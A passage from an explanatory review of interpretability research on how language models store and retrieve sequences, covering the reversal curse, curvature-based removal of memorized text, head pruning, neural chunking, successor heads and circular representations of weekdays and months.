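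The likely cause is next-token training. Training on "A is B" requires the model to predict B from A, and the update may add information about B to its representation of A. The model never has to predict A from B, so it gets no training signal to add information about A to its representation of B. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic" for this reason.

The associative memory described earlier shows the same asymmetry. Let e(A) and e(B) be the cue vectors for A and B, and u(A) and u(B) the output vectors. Training on "A is B" adds the outer product u(B) e(A)ᵀ to the matrix. If B later serves as the cue, this product returns

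u(B) × (e(A)·e(B)).

The dot product is close to zero if the two cues are unrelated, and whatever remains points to B instead of A. Retrieving A from B requires a second product, u(A) e(B)ᵀ, and only text in which B comes before A would add it.

Berglund and co-workers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, as with Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold personal information, although Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

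Later work supports the explanation based on training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their normal order, and greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, are also less affected by the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) contrasts them with ordinary models, which learn to predict text only from left to right.

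The next-token objective itself favours neither direction. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models trained entirely on reversed text learn about as well as ordinary ones, and attributes part of the reversal curse to this symmetry. Fixing the curse may not require a different kind of model. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict the next token.

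A model that can answer in both directions may still lack a single record of the fact. According to *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), reversal works only if training makes the model predict the entity it will later have to name, and the two directions then appear to be stored separately. This separation is less like human memory than the need to recall a sequence from its beginning. People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which learning one direction gives no help with the other.

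### Steep and flat directions in the weights

Deleting memories from the weights tests separateness more directly. One approach looks for them with the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly predictions get worse as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss is at a minimum, moving the weights a distance t in some direction raises it by about

½ h t²

where h is the curvature in that direction. For t = 0.1, a steep direction with h = 100 adds 0.5 to the loss, and a flat one with h = 0.1 adds 0.0005.

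Several earlier studies found that the loss on an individual memorized example rises steeply when the model's weights move in certain directions. The model fits such an example with precise weight values, so a small change to them can ruin the prediction. Yet Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorized text by deleting flat directions, in which the loss changes little.

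The two findings are compatible because Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts. Suppose 1,000 texts all depend on one direction, which has a curvature of 1 for each text and so an average of 1. If another direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for the other 999 texts, its average is 0.1. On average it is ten times flatter than the shared direction, but deleting it would ruin the model's recall of the memorized passage.

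Averaging over many texts dilutes the sharp directions of each one, as in the example. Merullo and colleagues write that these directions largely cancel out, but the quantity they average, the Fisher information, is built from squared gradients, which cannot be negative, so the directions do not cancel.

Computing the curvature for every combination of weights in a language model would be far too expensive, so the team approximated it for one feed-forward matrix W at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 7B and recorded two vectors at each position. One was the activation vector a that entered W. The other was the gradient g at its output, which shows how changes in the output would affect the loss. They then averaged the outer products:

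A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ.

The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular directions in the input, and each eigenvalue gives the strength of the activations along its direction. The eigenvectors of G do the same for the gradients. If v(j) is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ(j), and u(i) is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ(i), the matrix can be written as

W = sum over i and j of C(i,j) u(i) v(j)ᵀ

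where C(i,j) = u(i)ᵀ W v(j). The estimated curvature of each component is λ(i) × μ(j). It is high if inputs often point along v(j) and the loss is sensitive to outputs along u(i). The team kept the steepest components until they accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this for two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

Each component is an outer product, like a pair in an associative memory. But the components come from averages over millions of tokens, so deleting one does not delete a particular stored pair.

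### What the edit removed

The curvature edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model recited from 99.9% to 3.4%, on a test set where each continuation was 48 tokens long. For historical quotations, where the model had to produce the last eight tokens, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which learned from examples which passages to suppress, did almost as well on other training passages (6.0%), but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The curvature edit needed no list of passages to forget, although the team used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

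The edit had a cost in ordinary text prediction. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The effect on other abilities varied greatly:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
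| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Factual questions about companies' chief executives suffered most, with a drop of 78%, while questions about more common kinds of fact, such as the largest city in a country, changed little. Dilution predicts this difference, because knowledge needed in many texts lies in steep directions, while knowledge needed in few lies in flat ones. The flat directions therefore contain more than memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether arithmetic suffers because the model has memorized sums or because exact calculation relies on directions that little else uses.

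Recitation may differ less from the other abilities than the table suggests, because one wrong token fails a whole passage. If the edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would recite only about 3% of 48-token passages. Its output was usually very different from the original, but a single early mistake can also cause that. When the team changed the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3, which suggests that some of the memory had survived. The team does not claim to have removed it completely.

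It is also unclear how much of the success depends on curvature. A simpler edit, which removed the components that contribute least to the size of each matrix, left 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, at about the same perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of the quotations remained after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the simpler one.

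### Exact curvature in small networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea in networks small enough to calculate each layer's Fisher information exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them. When they kept only the steepest 45 or so directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. They found no such separation in the last layer.

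In another experiment, the researchers gave a tenth of the photographs wrong labels. When they calculated the curvature from only the correctly labelled photographs, keeping the steep directions across the whole network preserved performance on the real task better than recall of the wrong labels. When they included the mislabelled photographs, this difference disappeared across the whole network but remained in some individual layers, possibly because memorized examples were now common enough to contribute to the steep directions. The choice of text used to calculate the average curvature may therefore matter in language models too.

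They also trained a three-layer transformer to infer the rule linking pairs of inputs and outputs in its prompt. It first learned to handle new rules, then lost some of this ability as it memorized the rules in its training set. Deleting flat directions from the second feed-forward layer recovered about half the lost performance on new rules and made the model worse at the memorized ones. The same edit to the attention part of that layer only made the model worse.

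### Removing attention heads

By deleting weights, Eichin and co-workers found that recitation in full-sized models also depends on attention. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested the effect of removing many of a model's attention heads. They trained an on/off switch for every head and left the model's weights unchanged. The training penalized both active heads and any increase in the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then compared the resulting model with one that had lost the same number of heads at random, using memorized passages with 32-token prompts and continuations.

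| Model | Heads removed | Recited before | After chosen removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

Removing random heads reduced recitation about as much, so the chosen heads do not seem to have a special role in it. They differ from the random heads in that the models can still predict WikiText well without them. In Pythia 2.8B, removing the chosen heads lowered perplexity on WikiText slightly, from 7.6 to 7.3, whereas removing random heads raised it to 18.3. Removing a different set, chosen on another benchmark, also reduced recitation, which again suggests that no small group of heads is responsible.

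Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using one part of a benchmark and measured performance only on another part of it. The edited models may have become specialized for that kind of text, so the results do not show that the models kept their general abilities.

The removal also made the models less confident. In Pythia 2.8B, the average gap between the scores of the two likeliest tokens fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorized passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other text. A gap of 8.79 makes the likeliest token about 6,600 times as probable as the second, while a gap of 3.60 makes it about 37 times as probable. The average lead is still large, but losing it at a few positions is enough to break a 32-token recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test unmemorized text that is equally predictable, so the effect may apply to all confident predictions rather than only to memorized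 ones.

### Removing one passage

Deleting flat directions or attention heads reduces recitation in general, but neither method can target a particular passage. If a passage is a separate item, an edit should be able to remove it and leave other memorized passages intact, even those of a similar kind.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) designed two tests for methods meant to find where a model stores a sequence. In one, they wrote new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether the methods found those weights. In the other, they switched off the neurons that a method had linked to a memorized sequence and measured how much of the sequence the model could no longer reproduce. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

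The correct answer to the first test is known only because Chang and colleagues put the information in one place. A method that passes can find localized information, but normal training may spread a passage more widely. The second test uses naturally memorized sequences, and nobody knows where the model stores those. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorization, but switching them off often damaged other memorized sequences too.

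Such damage is expected if many sequences share the same weights. But switching off neurons is a crude way to separate sequences, because a passage could have its own direction in the weights, spread over many neurons that also serve other passages.

Bernstein and co-workers calculated the Fisher information for one training image at a time and removed its steepest directions from the first layer. The network then gave a mislabelled photograph its true label more often than the wrong one it had memorized. Removing nine directions still left accuracy on the mislabelled photographs as a group at 99.8%. Deletion was less selective for the noise images, where removing nine directions for one image lowered accuracy on the whole group from 100% to 75.6%. Some individual memories in these networks are thus fairly separate, but each consists of one label out of ten, while a passage consists of many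 tokens that also appear in other texts.

A model may be able to retrieve something elsewhere even if an edit damages the place where it normally retrieves it. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process the name for the model to answer "German". In the layers they skipped, they replaced the hidden states for Merkel with those for someone whose mother tongue is different, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

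The sets averaged about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the name's input vectors as a layer, and many sets skipped layers. No single layer supplied the fact. When the team allowed the search to use later layers, it found a second working set for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The second sets were longer and ended deeper in the network. For about a third of the prompts, combining the start of one set with the end of the other also worked.

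Not every layer in such a set necessarily stores part of the fact. The early layers may join "Angela" and "Merkel" into a name, which the model needs for any question about her. Hochman and colleagues also do not know whether the model uses the alternative layers in ordinary processing or only when an experiment interferes with it. Many texts mention Merkel's language in different words, so the model has had many chances to learn the fact in more than one way. A passage seen in only one wording may have fewer alternative layers.

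## Searching the activations for recurring patterns

In the experiments so far, researchers started from a known passage or fact and looked for the parts of a model that produce it. They can also record a model's activity while it processes ordinary text, look for recurring patterns, and work out what they correspond to. In principle, this could reveal units that nobody thought to test for.

### Neurons that respond to n-grams

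The simplest pattern is a single active neuron, such as the one Geva and colleagues found for text ending in "substitutes". *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) surveyed such neurons in OPT, Meta's family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the early layers, many neurons were active only after particular tokens or n-grams. Many others, including more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model, were never active on a large and varied body of text. The output vectors of the token and n-gram detectors raised the scores of likely next tokens. They also removed information about the token that triggered them, which may contribute to token erasure.

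Most phrases probably have no such neuron of their own. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found that early layers represent many features with combinations of neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated things. If one neuron responds to "social security" and "magnetic field", and another to "social security" and "prime factors", only "social security" of these phrases activates both. The newer account by Garcia and colleagues, in which the key is the pattern over all the neurons in a layer, is consistent with this.

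### Regularities in the data and in the network

In *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) also argue that neurons devoted to a single concept are too rare to explain a network. They look for patterns across many neurons instead, and borrow the idea of chunking from psychology. In chunking, people make sense of a stream of sights or sounds by picking out parts that recur. If a network's activity also contains recurring parts, people might be able to understand it in the same way.

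This search depends on the reflection hypothesis, which holds that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. A weak form is almost certainly true. A network computes its activity from its input, so similar inputs tend to produce similar activity, even before training. The hypothesis becomes informative when training changes the patterns of activity, or when those patterns depend on more than the current token.

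Wu and colleagues developed three methods for finding the patterns. A longer version of the work, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

### Turning activity into symbols

The first method, discrete sequence chunking, is for small networks. Its input is the series of hidden states that a network produces while reading a sequence. For each neuron separately, the method sorts the activations into a few clusters and replaces each activation with its cluster's number. Each hidden state then becomes a string of digits. Suppose a network has two neurons with three clusters each (0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high):

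| Input | E | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| String | 00 | 20 | 12 | 01 | 22 | 00 |

The method then repeatedly merges the most common adjacent strings, much as byte-pair encoding merges characters. One round might join 20 to 12 and 01 to 22, and the next might join those two pairs. The output is a dictionary of patterns, some several time steps long. With 4,096 neurons and just two clusters each, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible strings, so hardly any would recur exactly.

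The team tested the method on small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a single hidden state forward. They trained the networks to predict sequences in which ABCD occurred at regular intervals among either long runs of E or random Es, Fs and Gs. The activity showed a recurring pattern at each ABCD, and a lookup table from strings to input symbols identified every input correctly on test data.

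These results are less impressive than they seem. The network computes each state partly from the current symbol, so that symbol can be easy to recover from the state. Also, A, B, C and D occurred only inside ABCD in these sequences, so running the same merging procedure on the text would have found ABCD without the network.

Replacing the states gives better evidence because it shows that the network uses them. In one test, the network had read E and then A, and was about to predict B. When the researchers replaced its state with the one typical of A and supplied B as the next input, it predicted C. When they gave it the state typical of C and the input D, it predicted E, which normally follows ABCD.

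In another test, two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN and then trained on a new word, ABCDLMN. Whenever one network reached D, the researchers gave it the state and input it would have had at the K of JKLMN, so that it predicted L. It learned the new word faster than the other network. A state from one word can therefore help the network continue another, which resembles reusing a chunk in a larger sequence. But the researchers chose when to replace the state and which state to use, so the network did not have to find the rest of the word itself.

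### The same letters in different words

Two further experiments come closer to testing the hypothesis. In one, the vocabulary was CDAB, AB and ABCD. The trained network's activity contained more distinct patterns than an untrained network's. The team interprets this as a sign that training creates new states to distinguish the same letters in different contexts. Their example is AB, which should lead to E when it stands alone and to CD when it begins ABCD. A network that reads from left to right cannot make this distinction, because the two words are identical until the third letter. It can distinguish AB at the start of a word from AB at the end of CDAB, and such differences may explain the extra patterns.

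The other experiment built a vocabulary in stages, starting with single letters. Each stage joined two randomly chosen words to make a new one. With more stages, the networks' activity contained more patterns and longer ones. But a count of patterns doesn't show that the network builds the long ones out of the short ones. The count would also rise if the network reused nothing and a short word such as AB had a different state in every word that contained it.

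### Averaging over a known word

The second method, population averaging, is for large models and requires a label, such as a word whose occurrences the researchers can find. They record the hidden states at all its occurrences and average them. They then keep only the neurons that stayed within a set tolerance of their average every time. ("Neuron" here means one entry of the hidden state, not a unit in a feed-forward layer.) Suppose the hidden state has three entries and "cheese" occurs three times:

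| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Third "cheese" | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, neurons 1 and 2 qualify and neuron 3 does not. The pattern for "cheese" is then (1.0, −0.2) on those two neurons. A new state h counts as an instance if

‖h − m‖² / d ≤ Δ

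where m is the average and both vectors include only the selected neurons, d is the number of entries in the full hidden state, and Δ is the largest value of the left-hand side at any occurrence in the training data. Here Δ is 0.02/3, or about 0.007. A state of (1.05, −0.25, −2.0) qualifies, since its distance is only 0.002. A state of (0.2, −0.2, 0.4) does not, although its third entry matches the average exactly.

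The output is thus a detector. The team tests it on new text by counting the occurrences it finds and its false alarms. They try 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and choose the one that does best on the training data. Because Δ is the largest deviation in that data, the detector finds every training occurrence at any tolerance, so the choice depends only on the false alarms.

The selection rule requires a neuron to be consistent, but it doesn't require the neuron to be specific to the word, so a neuron that hardly ever changes will qualify for every word. Wu and colleagues justify the averaging with the law of large numbers, by which an average over many occurrences approaches the true mean. But an average over every seventeenth token would also approach its true mean, so this isn't evidence that the word has its own pattern.

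### Words in Llama 3 and other models

In Llama 3 8B, the team extracted patterns for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in every layer. The detectors found most occurrences of their words with few false alarms, and distinguished the three words. The team plots these rates by layer but does not quote them in the text. Detection worked better in early layers than late ones, probably because later layers change the state according to its context. The team acknowledges that averaging blurs these contextual differences.

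Some of the success in early layers must come from the tokens themselves, because a detector for a single-token word would work perfectly on the input vectors, before the first layer processes them. The team also extracted patterns for the 100 most frequent English words, almost all of which are probably single tokens in Llama 3's large vocabulary. A word split into several tokens would be a better test, especially if its last token also ends other words.

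The search also covered states up to two tokens before or after each word. "Cheese" had distinct patterns as the current word, a recent word and an upcoming word. Fewer neurons qualified for the upcoming word than for the current or recent one.

The later version of the work extends the method to other designs, including the recurrent model RWKV and the state space model Mamba. In slides for the conference, Wu and colleagues also describe a pattern for a kind of story. In the training example, someone buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. A test story about buying a latte followed the same sequence of events, while the control stories, such as one where someone microwaves leftovers and eats them on the couch, did not. The controls also differ in content, since nobody in them buys anything. A detector for buying food or drink could therefore pass this test without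 representing the sequence. Control stories with the same events in a different order would rule out that possibility.

### Inserting and suppressing a pattern

To test whether Llama 3 uses the patterns, the team replaced the selected neurons' values with their averages at one position in a prompt. Given the prompt "Hello, how are you doing?", the unaltered model introduced itself as a law student who loved art. With the "cake" pattern inserted, it wrote about how sweet cakes are, and with the "cheese" pattern, it wrote about cheese. According to the conference slides, this worked for many concepts and several types of prompt. In the opposite test, the team set the selected neurons to zero in prompts that would normally lead to the corresponding word, and the model could then avoid it.

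These are causal effects, but their size is hard to interpret without controls. If most of the 4,096 neurons qualify for "cheese", overwriting them amounts to placing the word in the prompt, and any language model might then continue on that topic. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that a word's hidden state can stand in for the word. Setting many neurons to zero can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to cheese. Useful controls would be overwriting the neurons with the average state of an unrelated word and suppressing an equal number of other neurons.

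### Averages and concept directions

Researchers usually represent a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. As *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) explains, they train a linear probe for the concept and take the direction perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary. A simpler method, called difference in means, subtracts the average hidden state for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it.

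The averaged pattern is a region around a point, not a direction, but the two are closely related. Multiplying out the squared distance turns the detector's condition into

m·h ≥ (‖h‖² + ‖m‖² − dΔ) / 2.

If all states have about the same length on the selected neurons, the right-hand side is nearly constant. The detector then only checks whether the state points far enough along m, as a linear classifier would. The detector and a linear classifier differ when lengths vary. For example, the state (3.0, −0.6) points in the same direction as the "cheese" pattern (1.0, −0.2) but is three times as long. A linear classifier would normally treat it as a strong case of "cheese", but the distance rule would reject it.

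The choice of neurons is another difference, though possibly an artificial one. Rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to compensate would leave the model's output unchanged. Directions would rotate with everything else, but a different set of neurons would pass the tolerance test. The selection therefore depends partly on the choice of axes, unless training has given individual entries a special role.

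Wu and colleagues report that their patterns decode concepts from language models better than even the best single direction from a sparse autoencoder. The comparison is uneven because the patterns are averaged over labelled occurrences of the concept, while the autoencoder learned its directions without labels. The autoencoder may also have split "cheese" among several directions. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, compares both kinds of method on labelled examples. Representation-based methods such as difference in means detected concepts best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Doing better than an autoencoder therefore does not show that the averaged pattern is better than an ordinary direction. A comparison with difference in means on the same labelled words would test that.

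### One position or several

In psychology, a sequential chunk consists of several items in order. Discrete sequence chunking can find patterns that last several time steps, but the team used it only on small networks. In language models, each pattern is instead a region of states at a single position, which for a word of several tokens is the position of its last token.

This doesn't rule out a chunk, because a single code for the whole word could well be there. The detokenization experiments point to the same position. But a researcher can't tell from the pattern how the word's tokens are linked or where the unit begins. In the experiments on neighbouring positions, the pattern differed at each distance from the word instead of persisting. Wu and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and leave unsupervised discovery of multi-token chunks to future research.

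### A dictionary learned from *Emma*

The third method, unsupervised chunk discovery, needs no labels. Its input is a large set of hidden states from one layer, and its output is a dictionary of K vectors. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize

loss = −(average over states x of the highest cosine similarity between x and any entry).

Each state pulls only its most similar entry towards itself. If a state has similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 to three entries, only the first entry moves. This essentially groups states by direction. After training, the method labels each state with its most similar entry, which turns a passage of text into a series of symbols.

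The team ran Llama 3 8B on sentences from Jane Austen's novel *Emma* and learned a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer. In the early layers, different commas tended to activate similar entries, as did different adjectives, but this pattern disappeared in later layers. To interpret the entries, the team tagged the first 5,000 words of the novel by part of speech and found the entry that correlated most with each tag. They report that some entries responded only to one tag, such as possessive nouns. The correlations were highest in early layers but persisted in later ones.

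These correlations need a baseline. With 2,000 entries and 5,000 words, each entry applies to 2.5 words on average. If a tag occurs five times in the sample, an entry that is active for only one of those words has a correlation of about 0.45 with the tag because both are rare, even if it is active nowhere else. The possessive example may also be trivial. The standard tag set has no tag for possessive nouns, only one for the ending "'s", which is almost always the same token. An entry that is active on this token would match the tag without representing any grammar. The team could test for this by comparing the entries with the identity of the current token, or with a dictionary learned from an untrained model.

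The dictionary also assigns each state to only one category. A state at "cheese" might reflect the word, its role as an object and the subject of the conversation. A sparse autoencoder can represent all three as a sum of three directions. The dictionary is easier to read, but it needs separate entries for combinations that an autoencoder can build from parts.

### Autoencoders that take account of order

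An ordinary sparse autoencoder treats each token position separately. Its training objective adds up the errors on individual states, so shuffling all the states from a book would not change the objective. The autoencoder can still detect a familiar sequence, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. At the last token of "Star Wars", for example, one direction could respond to the whole name. But training does not encourage the autoencoder to connect its directions at "Star" with those at "Wars", or to keep the same direction active throughout a phrase.

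Ordinary autoencoders often recover directions tied to particular tokens, although the meaning of a text usually changes slowly from one token to the next. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore adds a contrastive term to the training objective, which rewards high-level directions for being similarly active at adjacent tokens. Other directions can still change with each token. In a passage about cheese that contains "the", "milk" and "is", a direction for the topic should stay active over all three, while the directions for the individual words and their grammar change from token to token.

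Rewarding the autoencoder for directions that change smoothly across a text gave smoother, more coherent directions, and it reconstructed the hidden states about as well as before. The training objective guarantees some of that smoothness. The method also separated meaning from syntax, which is more informative because it received no labels for either. But a direction that stays active through a passage about cheese represents the passage's subject and not a stored sequence, and it might stay just as active if the sentences were shuffled. To find a stored sequence this way, researchers would need a direction that turns on at the start of a fixed phrase, stays on until the end, and does not respond to the same words in another order.

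Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, use context differently. They argue that ordinary autoencoders implicitly assume that the concepts at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens. Language models violate this assumption, because their hidden states depend strongly on context and their statistics change over the course of a text. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each hidden state into a part that can be predicted from the preceding context and a part that is new:

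state at t = predictable part + new part.

In a story that moves from a kitchen to a train, the predictable part should carry the setting from token to token, and the new part should be large when the scene changes. In tests, the method identified such boundaries between events. It also correctly parsed garden path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", in which a reader first takes "man" for a noun and must then reinterpret it as a verb. Standard sparse autoencoders had marked difficulty with both tasks.

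The event boundaries relate to the third property of a chunk, which is that links are strong inside it and weak across its boundary. A well-known phrase might likewise have a small new part at each of its later tokens and a larger one at the first token after the phrase. However, a state can also be predictable because of grammar or a topic already mentioned. Comparing memorized phrases with unfamiliar ones that are equally predictable would show whether the method can distinguish storage from ordinary prediction.

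## How ordered lists and hidden states are laid out in the activations

The methods so far look for a pattern that stands for a particular word or phrase. A model could also represent a sequence by where its items lie in the space of hidden states. If the vectors for the weekdays lie in order along a curve, the model can get from one day to the next by moving along it, without storing the week as a string of words.

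### A head that moves one step on

Some attention heads perform such a step. Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) searched for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". They passed a token's input vector through the first feed-forward layer, then through the matrices that a head applies to whatever it attends to, and finally through the model's output matrix. A head succeeds on "Monday" if "Tuesday" then scores higher than any other day. The test covered numbers, number words, ordinals such as "first", letters, and the names and abbreviations of days and months. A successor head succeeds on more than half of these tokens, and the team found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports one that succeeded on 91% of number words, compared with an average of 3% for all heads. Unlike an induction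 head, a successor head can continue a list that has not yet appeared in the prompt.

A head that works on so many lists presumably needs a common code for position. Gould and colleagues propose that the vector for a list item is roughly a sum of two parts:

v(February) ≈ position(2) + list(months).

Two linear maps were trained on Pythia 1.4B to extract a word's position in an ordered list and which list it belongs to. Combining the position from the Roman numeral "VI" with the list from "Monday" gave "Saturday", although the maps' training data contained no Roman numerals. The method failed only for the numerals I, V and X, probably because they are also letters of the alphabet.

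Sparse autoencoders showed that part of the position code is the last digit. One direction responded to "2", "32" and "172", and also to "February", "second" and "twelve". A probe trained to read the last digit of numerals was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other lists. Replacing the direction for 5 with the direction for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head favour "eighth".

This editing was less reliable on other lists. When the new digit was higher than the old one, the edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. Edits to a lower digit often failed because successor heads are biased towards later items, and the method did not work at all for days or letters. The evidence for a shared code is good for numbers and months but weaker for days.

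A successor head could produce the months from January to December by repeating the same step, without a record of the whole list. In 128 passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, list continuation accounted for 38% of the improvement in prediction from the best successor head in Pythia 1.4B. That head also completed acronyms.

### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which puts Sunday next to Monday. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and plotted the part of the hidden states that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. A position on the circle takes two coordinates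 that depend on each other, so no single direction can represent the day.

On a circle, "two days after Saturday" could be a rotation. Seven days divide 360° into steps of about 51.4°. If Monday is at 0°, Saturday is five steps further on:

5 × 360°/7 ≈ 257.1°.

Two more days add 102.9°, which brings the total to 360°, the same point as 0°, so the answer is Monday. Simple counting would give day 7, which does not exist when the days run from 0 to 6, but the circle wraps round by itself. In coordinates, rotating a day at angle θ by an angle φ gives

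cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

and a similar formula for the sine. The formula multiplies a number that depends on the day by one that depends on the number of days to add, so a purely linear layer cannot compute it.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them questions of this kind. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The team then changed the hidden state at the name of the day, moving its position on the circle to that of another day and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire hidden state did. When they tried points across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

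Later layers thus use the circle to identify which day the question is about, but they don't necessarily find the answer by rotating it. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would get by guessing.

### Adding first and wrapping round later

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition to answer calendar questions. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. If it counts Monday as day 1, it computes "two days after Saturday" as 6 + 2 = 8 and must then convert 8 into Monday.

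The model combines the two inputs in the feed-forward part of layer 18, at the last token of the question. The team could not reliably find a circle for the answer there; it appeared only in layers 22 to 25. They also patched the relevant part of the hidden state from the sum "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model tended to answer "February". The reverse patch, from a month question into a sum, made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The results matched the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. Even when the model had named the wrong month, the patch often showed that it had added correctly. This is consistent with its errors occurring mostly when the answer had to wrap round to the start of the cycle.

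The model represents the sum on separate circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, much like the directions that Gould and colleagues found. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, compute the sum for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. To steer answers by changing these circles, however, the team had to exaggerate them tenfold, so later layers probably use other information too.

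These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day that went into the calculation. The shape of a representation is not enough to tell which operation the model performs on it.

### Where the circles come from

If models don't need the circle for the calculation, it must have some other origin. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace it to how often words occur near each other. They began with simple word-embedding models, which give each word one vector and learn only from counts of these co-occurrences. The dot product of two vectors roughly reflects how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict.

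Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. Four vectors with exactly these dot products are

winter (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0), autumn (0, −1).

They lie in order around a circle, although the scores say nothing about circles and the model never had to recite the seasons. Karkada and colleagues proved a general version. If the score of two items depends only on their distance around a cycle of n items, the coordinates of item i are

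a₁ cos(2πi/n), a₁ sin(2πi/n), a₂ cos(4πi/n), a₂ sin(4πi/n), …

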